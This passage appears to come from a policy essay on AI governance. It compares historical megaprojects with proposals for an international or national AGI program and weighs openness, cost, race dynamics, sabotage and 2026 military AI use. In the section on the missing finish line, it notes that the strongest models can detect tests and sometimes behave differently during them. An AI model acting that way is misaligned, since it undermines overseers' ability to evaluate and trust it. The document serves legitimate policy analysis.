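The EU's other measure is much larger. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", computing centers that could train frontier models. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Europe already pays for 19 smaller "AI factories". Four of the new sites would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together, all seven would have at least 600,000 chips.

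The advertised total is €30 billion, about what the blueprint asked for. Governments would provide €10 billion and private investors the rest. But the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Any further EU money depends on the bloc's next long-term budget, as Open Future points out.

Private consortia would build and run the AI gigafactories, and EuroHPC and participating countries would buy computing time from them, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Eighteen member states have signed up to buy jointly (Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*). The plan would give Europe more computers, but no common laboratory with its own researchers and models.

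The Commission originally planned to close bidding on 12 November 2026, choose the winners by early 2027 and have construction start that year, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. EuroHPC extended the bidding deadline a week before it expired. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists deadlines of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027, so selection and construction may be delayed too.

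Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of applying a popular name to something else. They are right that neither measure resembles CERN. RAISE is close to the modest version of the idea, with shared resources for scientists. The gigafactories could one day supply a European laboratory with computing power, but nobody has founded that laboratory nearly two years after the blueprint.

### Bostrom's alternative

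The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more private companies develop AGI and sell shares to people, pension funds and governments around the world, including those of the host country's rivals. A single country might own up to 20 percent. The host government would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing a dangerous product or training a stronger model. In return, it would promise not to nationalize them.

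Investors might doubt that promise, so Bostrom suggests ways to make it harder to break. A company could put data centers in several countries. It could also give a group of foreign governments digital keys and program its American data centers to stop unless enough of those governments kept sending approval.

Bostrom's main argument against a national project is that an American one would exclude the 95.8 percent of the world's population who aren't American from ownership and influence. He compares the two models using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. A project shared equally among Americans alone would have a coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

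The comparison is weaker than it looks because it equates owning shares with having influence. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry 1,000 votes and might go to the founders, so control could be much more concentrated than ownership. Bostrom acknowledges that poor people would have very little say unless governments or charities bought shares for them.

Bostrom's practical reasons are better. His model resembles the present situation, doesn't need a huge public budget, and relies on property law that courts already enforce. Both the company and the government would hold real power, so neither could easily control AGI alone. Foreign governments and their wealthy citizens would also profit from the leading project, which might make them a little less eager to race against or sabotage it.

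The 95.8 percent figure doesn't apply to a CERN for AGI. Bostrom concedes that such a project might be fairer than a national one and more acceptable to the great powers, but he objects that it would be slow to set up, might not keep pace with companies, and would have trouble guarding its secrets because its staff would come from all over the world. He also doubts that any version now feasible would be big enough to gain a commanding lead. Intelsat, the treaty organization that built a global satellite network, did not prevent the Soviet Union from creating a rival system.

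In Bostrom's model, "open" describes who can invest, and the public might learn less about the work than it would from a state project with a published budget. Bostrom lists disclosure rules among the drawbacks of selling shares on a stock exchange, since competitors could learn from what a company reveals. He mentions listing on the exchanges in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands as a way to minimize disclosure.

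### Inspections first

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe see a CERN for AI as a distraction. Governments might pay for a laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, but it would add another competitor and probably do little for safety. A version that could make AI safer would require those companies to stop racing and merge, which they would resist. These critics think the world needs enforcement more than research, so governments should first agree on limits and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

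Nuclear history does not quite follow that order, because governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the objection is serious for the European blueprint, which aims for the laboratory to build some of the world's most advanced models one day and to set an example on safety that other developers will follow. A laboratory well behind the leaders would have trouble setting that example.

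Proponents of the international version reply that inspections are not enough. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage uses the crisis over Iran's nuclear program as his example. Inspectors could find the biggest data centers and check what happens to the chips, but he does not expect inspections to prevent international crises over AI.

Governments could also create both an inspection agency and a joint laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a plan in which only countries that accepted verifiable rules on safe computing could import large numbers of chips. The laboratory would do all frontier training and share its models under the inspectors' supervision.

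This plan already incorporates much of the objection. A joint laboratory cannot be the only place for frontier training unless somebody can detect and stop such training elsewhere, while inspections could begin without a laboratory. However, the first step in Brundage's scenario includes developing chips that report their location and resist tampering. Inspectors would need such chips too, so governments could start by developing them without settling which institution comes first.

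### How much of CERN would remain

The three designs differ most from CERN's Convention on publication and military work.

| | CERN's Convention | Brundage | Petropoulos and colleagues | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty | Undecided | EU Joint Undertaking | Company law, perhaps with treaties |
| Votes | One per country | Undecided, with wider approval for riskier decisions | Partly by contribution | By type and number of shares |
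| Military work | None | None, or defensive work only | Dual-use research in the upper tier | Possible, under the host government's rules |
| Results | Open to everyone | Some science open, weights secret | Open unless dangerous | Mostly the company's choice |

Brundage keeps CERN's global and civilian purpose but gives up full publication. Petropoulos and colleagues keep public control and openness by default, but replace the treaty with a faster arrangement. Bostrom keeps only the idea that many countries should have a stake. The EU's own measures include some shared funding, but no central laboratory or separate treaty.

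Hoos and Irgens want to follow CERN most closely. They list six attributes that they think made it successful, including its treaty, its purely public funding, its single site and its independence from industry and individual governments. They don't list its duty to publish or its ban on military work, so a laboratory could have all six attributes and still keep its models secret or work for the armed forces.

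## What the cases show about openness and speed

The Genesis Mission is a year old and nobody has founded a CERN for AI, so evidence about results has to come from the older projects. The table gives costs without adjusting for inflation. It counts years from the decision to pursue the goal, except for the Super Collider, where it counts from Congress's first construction funding.

| Project | Existence and purpose | Budget | Milestones | Technical content | Years to goal | Planned cost | Final cost | Outcome |
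|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret | 3.5 | $0.4–0.5 billion | Over $2 billion | Atomic bomb, 1945 |
| Apollo | Public | Public | Public | Partly public | 8 | $20–40 billion | $25.4 billion | Moon landing, 1969 |
| Soviet Moon landing | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret | Never; ended after 10 | 0.7 billion rubles | 2.4 billion rubles by 1973 | Four failed launches |
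| Human Genome Project | Public | Public | Public | Public | 13 | $3 billion | $3.6 billion | Sequence, 2003 |
| Super Collider | Public | Public but unreliable | Public | Public | Never; ended after 4 | $5.9 billion | $2 billion spent; last estimate over $11 billion | Canceled, 1993 |
| Large Hadron Collider | Public | Public | Public | Public | 14 to first beam, 17.5 to the Higgs boson | 2.6 billion francs | 4.6 billion francs | Higgs boson, 2012 |

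Some of the costs are not quite comparable. The Apollo estimates date from 1963, two years into the program. CERN's first budget for the LHC left out its own staff, so the real overrun was smaller than it looks. Inflation explains the genome project's overrun.

Open projects look faster than they were when timed from the government's commitment, because much of the public argument came before it. DeLisi had the idea of sequencing the genome more than four years before the project officially started. By contrast, Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb three months after asking whether one was feasible.

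The number of years a project took is also a poor measure of speed by itself, because building a bomb and sequencing a genome are different amounts of work. It is fairer to compare each project with its own schedule. Apollo met its deadline, the genome project finished two years early, and the LHC started three years late. The Super Collider was never finished, and the Soviet Union never landed a cosmonaut on the Moon.

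### Can, does and survives

People who cite these projects often conflate three claims: that an open project can be fast, that openness makes it faster, and that openness keeps it going.

Apollo reached the Moon on time, which is enough to show that an open project can be fast and that a very ambitious state project does not have to be secret. The Manhattan Project shows that a secret project can also succeed. The hydrogen bomb project falls in between, because it was publicly announced but its design was secret.

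These cases do not give a success rate. Three of the four open projects in the table reached their goal, as did one of the two secret ones, which is only weak evidence for openness. If secrecy made no difference, the secret pair would still include at least one of the two failures 60 percent of the time, because 9 of the 15 possible pairs of projects do. Even that calculation treats the six projects as a random sample, which they are not.

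Testing whether openness makes a project faster would require running the same project once openly and once in secret. The Moon race comes closest, but the two sides also differed in wealth, organization and starting date. In the other cases, too, the effect of openness or secrecy is hard to separate from other causes. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, attribute the bomb's success to half a century of earlier nuclear physics, a sharply defined problem, an unusual concentration of experts, enormous funding and the fear of Germany. They also think the experts had to be isolated under strict secrecy, but they don't separate the effect of secrecy from that of gathering so many good physicists in one place.

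Apollo cost more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project after inflation, even though the United States was not fighting for its survival. This counts against the doubt that a state would spend on such a scale outside wartime. A powerful rival seems to have been enough to justify the spending.

Funding distinguishes the successes from the failures better than secrecy does. The four projects that reached their goals got roughly the money they needed, though CERN had to borrow, while the Soviet landing program and the Super Collider both ran short. All six projects had a clear physical goal, so having one doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures, though it may still be necessary for success.

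Mature technology also matters, and modern weapons programs provide better evidence for this. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 43 major programs had taken an average of 11 years to deliver a first usable capability. The Pentagon also has a faster route, meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, and many then struggled to deliver anything usable. The F-15EX fighter, which began with mature technology, reached full production within five years. Most of these programs are slow even though they have published budgets and congressional oversight.

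Openness does not guarantee a project's survival either. It gives legislators regular chances to renew or withdraw their support, and Congress kept funding Apollo but canceled the Super Collider. Secrecy also doesn't protect a program once its funders lose confidence, as the cancellation of the secret Soviet Moon landing program shows.

### The projects nobody cites

Advocates of large state programs choose their examples from projects that worked, such as the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the Human Genome Project. They rarely cite failures such as the Superconducting Super Collider or the Soviet N-1 rocket. A reader who hears only about the successes could easily conclude that governments usually succeed when they try hard enough, whichever model they follow.

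The best-known attempt to count failures as well as successes is a database built by Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and his colleagues. It now covers more than 22,000 projects in 126 countries. Flyvbjerg's co-author Alexander Budzier said in Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) that half came in on or under budget, 8 percent were on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. Another co-author gave almost the same shares in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023).

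The largest projects do worse on cost. Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports that nine out of ten exceed their budgets and that the record had not improved in 70 years. Both private and public projects overrun. Since companies usually disclose less than governments do, this is a reason to doubt that public disclosure causes or prevents overruns.

*The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) reports that the average project cost 1.39 times its estimate and delivered 0.9 times the expected benefits. For the 327 projects with data on both costs and benefits, the ratios were 1.53 and 0.89. The genome project and the LHC did well by this standard. The secret projects had the worst overruns relative to their plans, but there are only two of them, and in both cases the engineers were building things they had never built before.

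These averages are a rough guide at best for a research program. Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester's sample of 2,062 public investments consists of bridges, buildings, bus lines, dams, power plants, rail, roads and tunnels, according to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021). A research program has fewer precedents to learn from than road builders, who have thousands of earlier roads.

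The measures also don't capture much of what makes a project successful. Budzier's example is the Sydney Opera House, which was far over budget and very late but is now one of the most famous buildings in the world. By contrast, a German supermarket company introduced a prizewinning accounting system on schedule, at a cost of €500 million, but a new chief executive abandoned it after fifteen months.

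### The record of classified programs

This evidence doesn't show whether secret programs do better or worse than open ones, because comparable public data are missing. GAO's 11-year average excludes classified programs, which account for a substantial part of military spending.

Congress took an interest in the question in the 1980s, when the Pentagon was spending much more on "special access" programs, which restrict information more tightly than ordinary classification does. Supporters said these programs finished early and under budget, and critics said they were badly managed. *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (Maroni 1989), a briefing for Congress, concluded that nobody could verify either claim from unclassified information. Maroni's impression was that a higher classification neither guaranteed good management nor encouraged waste.

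Auditors have published more about how the Pentagon supervised these programs than about what the programs achieved. GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1988) found that the department could not determine how many of them it had. GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989) examined about 30 and reported that auditors had trouble getting clearances in time. The number of contracts that exempted companies from the Pentagon's usual security inspectors had risen from 63 in 1971 to 1,061 in 1987. Supervision was improving by then, partly because Congress was pressing for it.

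GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) made the comparison that would help most: it compared the costs, delays and performance of special access programs with those of ordinary ones. But GAO released only an unclassified summary and describes the full report as classified.

The individual examples are mixed. Harrison (2009), in *Classified Funding in the FY 2010 Defense Budget Request*, counts the Corona spy satellites, the SR-71 reconnaissance plane and two stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2, as successes. He counts as a failure a newer spy satellite that the government canceled in 2005 after reportedly losing $4 billion. He adds that classified programs can sometimes deliver faster, but he offers no figures. *Pentagon's Secret Spending Reaches Post-Cold War High* (Los Angeles Times, 2006) reports that Steven Kosiak, an earlier analyst at Harrison's research group, blamed weak oversight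 for failures such as the A-12, a Navy attack aircraft canceled in 1991.

Flyvbjerg's *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports a $4 billion overrun on a Pentagon spy satellite program and an overrun of more than $5 billion on the International Space Station, which was public from the start. It calls both typical of defense and aerospace.

It is hard to know which way the list of known secret programs is biased. A stealth aircraft that works has to become public eventually, whereas a failure can stay secret, as the N-1 did for 15 years after its cancellation. That would make secret programs look better than they are. But Maroni noted that their successes generally got no more publicity than their failures, and some useful systems may still be secret.

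### Borrowed prestige

Several scholars object to how people use these examples. Martin and Halina write that those who invoke the Manhattan Project or Apollo want to borrow the authority of a famous success, and that one should check whether they deserve it. A proposal for a "new Apollo" sounds like a plan that has already worked once, even when it shares nothing with Apollo except its size. This objection still applies, though Martin and Halina's doubts about funding are dated because they wrote before AI companies began spending tens of billions of dollars a year.

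Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010) argue that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program are "misleading models" for climate policy. Climate policy depends on people everywhere adopting new technology quickly, while NASA only had to get a few astronauts to the Moon and back.

Critics of the analogies can also overestimate Apollo's popularity. A contributor to Boston Review's *Back Down to Earth* doubts that modern "missions" against inequality or climate change could win the public support Apollo had. The polls Launius collected weaken that contrast.

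Martin and Halina question whether the Manhattan Project should be called a success. It produced two kinds of working bomb in three years, but the physicists who foresaw a nuclear arms race had no effect on how the government used the bombs. The outcomes in the table are similarly narrow, since they cover only whether a project reached its stated goal, not what happened afterward.

Apollo still supports the claim that Congress can openly fund a hard technical project for a decade, but it is poor evidence that the next such project will work.

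### What openness contributed, and what it cost

The cases are better evidence for particular effects of openness than for any overall conclusion about speed. One such effect is the movement of information between organizations, which both the genome laboratories and NASA's contractors relied on. Even Pentagon spokesmen agreed, according to Maroni, that tighter security might reduce the free flow of ideas among people inside a program, though they considered the tradeoff worthwhile.

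A secret program can share information internally too, but security rules tend to multiply. In the 1980s, each special access program could set its own rules, and "elaborate, costly, and largely separate structures" developed around these programs, according to a review published by the Federation of American Scientists.

Outsiders also find faults that insiders miss or prefer not to mention. GAO exposed the Super Collider's missing costs, and a leak gave Congress the Phillips report on Apollo's troubled contractor. Sharon Weinberger, who wrote a book about fringe science at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that secrecy had shielded work on antimatter weapons and telepathy from scientific review. Finding a fault only helps if somebody acts on it, though, and the Energy Department did not change its accelerator estimates when GAO first objected.

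Public argument before a project starts can improve its plan. Budzier says most projects spend 3 to 5 percent of their total cost on planning, while those that deliver the expected benefits on time and on budget spend 20 to 30 percent. The genome project's critics probably helped it stay close to its estimate. But Congress had two years to examine the Super Collider and still approved it based on a bad estimate.

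If a legislature can stop a project every year, its managers have to plan for that, and they have a reason to make the project look cheaper and safer than it is. GAO has asked whether anyone can expect realistic estimates from a program's sponsors when honest ones might get it deferred or canceled. The N-1's low estimates suggest that secrecy doesn't remove this temptation.

A public deadline makes it embarrassing to slow down. During Apollo, scientists worried that this pressure might cause waste, and senators worried about safety. Soviet managers hurried too, though their deadlines were secret, so publicity is only part of the problem. CERN's dates were as public as NASA's, but no president had staked the country's reputation on them, and CERN could postpone the LHC when money ran short.

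## Where the comparison fails for a technology with military value

The Soviet Union could not have used the Apollo landing in a war, and the genome sequence mostly interested doctors and biologists. CERN could ban military work because its physicists did not expect to find anything an army would want. An AGI program could not separate civilian and military results so easily, because a model that can do nearly all intellectual work could also plan attacks, break into networks and help design weapons. NASA and the genome laboratories gave up little security by being open, but an AGI program might give up a lot, depending on what it published.

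### Stolen weights

Training accounts for most of a model's cost. Someone who steals the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training, and the owner may not notice the theft.

At the start of September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a limit applies to people who use the model through OpenAI's service, but a foreign intelligence agency with a copy of the weights could run the model on its own computers without it.

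This rules out publishing the weights of the strongest models, but it is a poor reason to hide the program. Soviet agents got into the Manhattan Project while almost all of Congress knew nothing about it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds conflicting views on secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the skeptics, thinks that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

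Ord's point applies more to ideas than to weights. A researcher can leave the building with an idea in their head, but weights are a very large file, which guards and technical controls can at least make hard to copy. A stolen copy also loses value when the owner trains a better model, and the thief needs a lot of chips to run it on a large scale. These limits would not reassure someone who, like Aschenbrenner, thinks that a lead of a few months could decide a war. But a spy would learn from a published budget only that the program is worth attacking, and any competent intelligence service already knows that about the leading AI companies.

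### What a rival learns from milestones

Rivals can read public milestones too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. In the model, the race can become more dangerous when the teams know more about one another's abilities.

In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gains at most one point by dropping its precautions, so skill matters more than recklessness when *µ* is high.

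A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.1.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose complete safety, so A wins with no risk of disaster. Lowering its safety level *s* by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.005. But it would also add a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005 that cancels the gain.

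If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety level at half its capability. A strong team is more careful because it expects to win and has more to lose, while a weak team will probably lose unless it takes more risk. Team A chooses 0.75 and team B chooses 0.55. A still wins, but now with a 25 percent risk of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, A can set its safety level no higher than its lead, which is 0.4. If A were any more careful, B could cut its own precautions, overtake A and still have some chance of building an AI that works, which B would prefer to losing. A therefore wins with a 60 percent risk of disaster.

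The two teams have the same skills in all three cases, and only their knowledge differs. Averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
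| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, public information is safer than private information. When taking risks can easily make up for a lack of skill, teams that see only their own modest abilities take large risks. A leader who can see that the other team is well behind can be more cautious. In the earlier example, A would choose complete safety if it knew that B's capability was only 0.3.

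More competitors usually make things worse. With five teams instead of two, the 42 percent in the first row rises to 67 percent. This supports merging the leading projects, as Aschenbrenner and Brundage both want, and it applies whether or not the merged project is secret.

No government can choose the safest column, because AI developers know a good deal about their own abilities. Governments can realistically choose only between the last two columns. For bitter rivals in the first row, full openness raises the risk by about 8 percentage points.

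That result depends on treating enmity as fixed. If openness made the teams less hostile, it could offset the risk it adds. With *µ* = 2, public information becomes as safe as private information once enmity falls from 1 to about 0.76. Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and reaching agreements. Nobody knows how to measure enmity between governments or how much a published budget would reduce it.

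The result also depends on the other assumptions. Each team picks its own safety level, and no law, treaty or inspector stops it from going lower. The first AI ends the race, so the second team cannot catch up. The teams learn only about capability, while a public program might also disclose how carefully it tests its models. That could help rivals agree to be careful, since neither side can keep such an agreement for long without some idea of what the other is doing.

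The model is therefore a reason for caution about publishing capability results, but it gives little reason to withhold costs or safety rules. Even for capability, a rival learns less from an announced date than from a demonstration, as the Soviet reaction to the Saturn test of May 1964 suggests. AI companies already demonstrate their models to any paying customer, so a state program would add to a rival's knowledge mainly if its models were well ahead of those on sale.

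### Sabotage

Rivals might also try to stop a program before it finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), respectively an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, other states would sabotage it. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and see it as a reason not to start a Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

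A threatened state would have two motives to attack a rival's AI program, as Barnett and Scher explain. It might fear what the rival would do with a powerful AI, or fear that the rival would lose control of it. It could begin with cyberattacks or by corrupting a model in training, and in the extreme case destroy data centers or the factories that supply their chips. The Manhattan Project did not face this danger because Germany and Japan did not know about the project, and the Soviet Union, then an ally, preferred to copy it.

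*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to critics and repeats the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less sure in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They point out that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and that cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a program. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either bombing the other's data centers over research that looks harmless. Rendall et al. think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

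Better security could make the situation worse. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, rivals would be left with only the threat of missile strikes, a situation the two consider dangerously unstable. Precautions that keep thieves away from the model weights would also keep out saboteurs, so a program that needs to prevent theft has more reason to reassure its rivals in some other way.

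Secrecy can calm a rival only if the rival never discovers the program. American satellites photographed the wrecked Soviet N-1 launch pad within weeks, and a computing center for AGI would be much larger and need its own power supply. A rival that saw the buildings without knowing their purpose would probably assume the worst. According to Barnett and Scher, deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work. Hendrycks and colleagues also favor transparency and inspections.

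Openness does not automatically reassure rivals, though. The U.S.-China commission wanted Congress to fund a program to race to and acquire AGI. A public law with that purpose would make public the kind of bid for dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to attack. Hatz cites a similar case from 1946, when the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw international control of atomic energy as a way to preserve the American lead.

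Inspection would also be harder than in nuclear arms control. Rendall and colleagues note that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. They suggest sharing methods for keeping AI under control, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But according to research that Hatz reviews, more complex nuclear safety technologies took more trust to share, because each side risked exposing something sensitive.

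On balance, a program that states a limited purpose and lets others verify it is less likely to provoke an attack than a secret one. But a program that openly seeks dominance may be no safer than one kept secret.

### The missing finish line

NASA had achieved its goal once its astronauts were back from the Moon. An AGI program would have no such clear endpoint, because people disagree about what counts as AGI. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it already exists. These views differ partly because people disagree about how fast AI is improving, and partly because they mean different things by AGI.

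Without an agreed definition of AGI, Congress could not easily tell whether the program had failed. Its managers could declare success early by choosing an easy test, or keep asking for money by switching to a harder one. Testing is also difficult because the strongest models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

An AGI law could set a measurable target in place of AGI itself, much as the genome project defined a finished sequence. One candidate is the tenfold speedup in research on AI algorithms that Anderson-Samways and Delaney used in their workshop. But measuring that speedup would require an estimate of how fast the research would have gone without AI, whereas geneticists already agreed on what a DNA base was and how to check one.

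Smaller goals would work better. Congress could require the program to pass a named set of safety tests before each larger training run, with independent testers running them and the results published. Outsiders could see whether the program had passed, and rivals would learn less from the results than from a list of what the model can do. The tests would still not establish when the program should stop. The Moon race ended partly because one side won, but a country that reached AGI would have an obvious reason to build something stronger.

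### Private money

When Kennedy asked for a Moon landing, no company was about to attempt one. In AI, private companies are ahead of every government and have far more money for the work than Apollo or the Manhattan Project had. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Adjusted for consumer prices, Apollo cost about $150 billion and the Manhattan Project a little over $30 billion. At that rate, the two companies' revenue would match the cost of Apollo in about 18 months.

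The spending figures are even larger than the revenue figures. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency expected $4 trillion of investment related to data centers by 2030 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). This is more than 25 times the cost of Apollo, though it covers the whole world and not all of it is for AI. By comparison, the Genesis Mission had collected a little over $5 billion in commitments from federal agencies in its first year.

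Private funding weakens the comparison with Apollo more than the companies' technical lead does. Congress could question NASA every year and cancel the Super Collider because it was paying for them. If investors pay for AGI, Congress cannot stop the work by withholding funds, and there is no public budget to examine.

The Manhattan Project is no better a precedent, because no companies were already building a bomb when the Army began. An AGI program, whether open or classified, would have to work through the existing AI companies or absorb them. NASA also relied on contractors, and Congress could attach conditions to federal AI contracts, such as audits and automatic reporting of serious incidents. It could also pass a law requiring disclosure from companies that take no federal money. But NASA struggled to find out what was going wrong at North American Aviation even though it was the company's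 customer, and a government that depended on one or two AI companies would have less leverage than NASA had.

Selling shares to the public may bring some financial openness. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to do so in September 2026, which would require them to publish their accounts. Shareholders would learn what the companies spend on computers, but they would have no power to demand the results of safety tests.

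### Military use and official secrecy in 2026

The armed forces already use AI in war, without waiting for AGI. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven system used AI to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

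Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school. If even he did not know, a rule limiting a public program's models to civilian use would be hard to check.

The Pentagon has also refused to disclose how senior officers use generative AI. The War Horse, a nonprofit news organization, is suing for the records, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026). Some of this secrecy is ordinary in wartime, since an enemy could exploit a description of how commanders choose targets. Withholding the findings on the school for nine months is harder to justify.

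Some civilian oversight of AI is now secret too. In early August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the strongest AI models before their release but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which organizations got early access to models and what law the framework rested on. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) describes the group's complaint that the administration created the process without legislation or congressional oversight.

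The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it told the group by letter that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list that came with the letter. The framework is seven pages long, and a draft executive order, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority, is another seven. The remaining 46 pages are mostly emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

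The government gave several reasons, including that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This may be true of parts of the framework, such as any that explain which dangerous abilities the testers look for and how. The partner lists came from companies' confidential customer lists, which businesses have a normal interest in protecting. It is much less plausible that all 60 pages must stay secret, including the legal basis for the process. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

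The framework only sets rules for testing and contains no model weights. If officials keep even those rules secret, they would probably keep an AGI program secret too, unless a law prevented them. The lawsuit did produce a list of the documents, with dates and page counts, because the government has to justify what it withholds.

### A partly open program

Each of these differences affects some of the four levels of openness more than others. The danger of theft is greatest for technical content, and the racing model applies mainly to results about capability. A program could therefore have a public purpose and budget but keep its weights and methods secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a program roughly like this for a technology that was at least as military.

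A public law would establish the program, state its purpose, and specify whether the armed forces may use the models, who can approve a larger training run, and who can stop one. Officials could classify particular military uses, but they would have to tell Congress if the program's main purpose changed. Officials had no such duty when the atomic bomb's target shifted from Germany to Japan. The law would also require the program to publish its safety rules, so that people could read them without having to sue.

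The program could publish its total budget and the main items in it, such as chips, power, salaries and safety research. A rival could use the spending on chips to estimate how large a model the program can train, but this would add only modestly to what it could learn by watching the data centers being built. In return, the public could see whether the program spent as much on safety as it had promised. The names of some suppliers and the details of security could stay secret.

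A published total can still leave out large costs, as the Super Collider's did, so auditors would need to see the secret accounts too. The law should give auditors clearances before the spending starts, so that they avoid the delays GAO encountered with special access programs.

Milestones are harder to publish. The program could disclose which safety tests it had run, who ran them, whether the model passed and what serious incidents had occurred. But a safety result often reveals a capability. When OpenAI said that Astra had reached a critical threshold in cybersecurity, it warned customers of a danger but also showed rivals what was possible. The program could reduce this problem by publishing only whether the model passed, without the score, or by waiting a few months. A delay would protect the program's lead but also prevent the public from objecting in time, so the program would have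 to give the full results immediately to somebody outside it.

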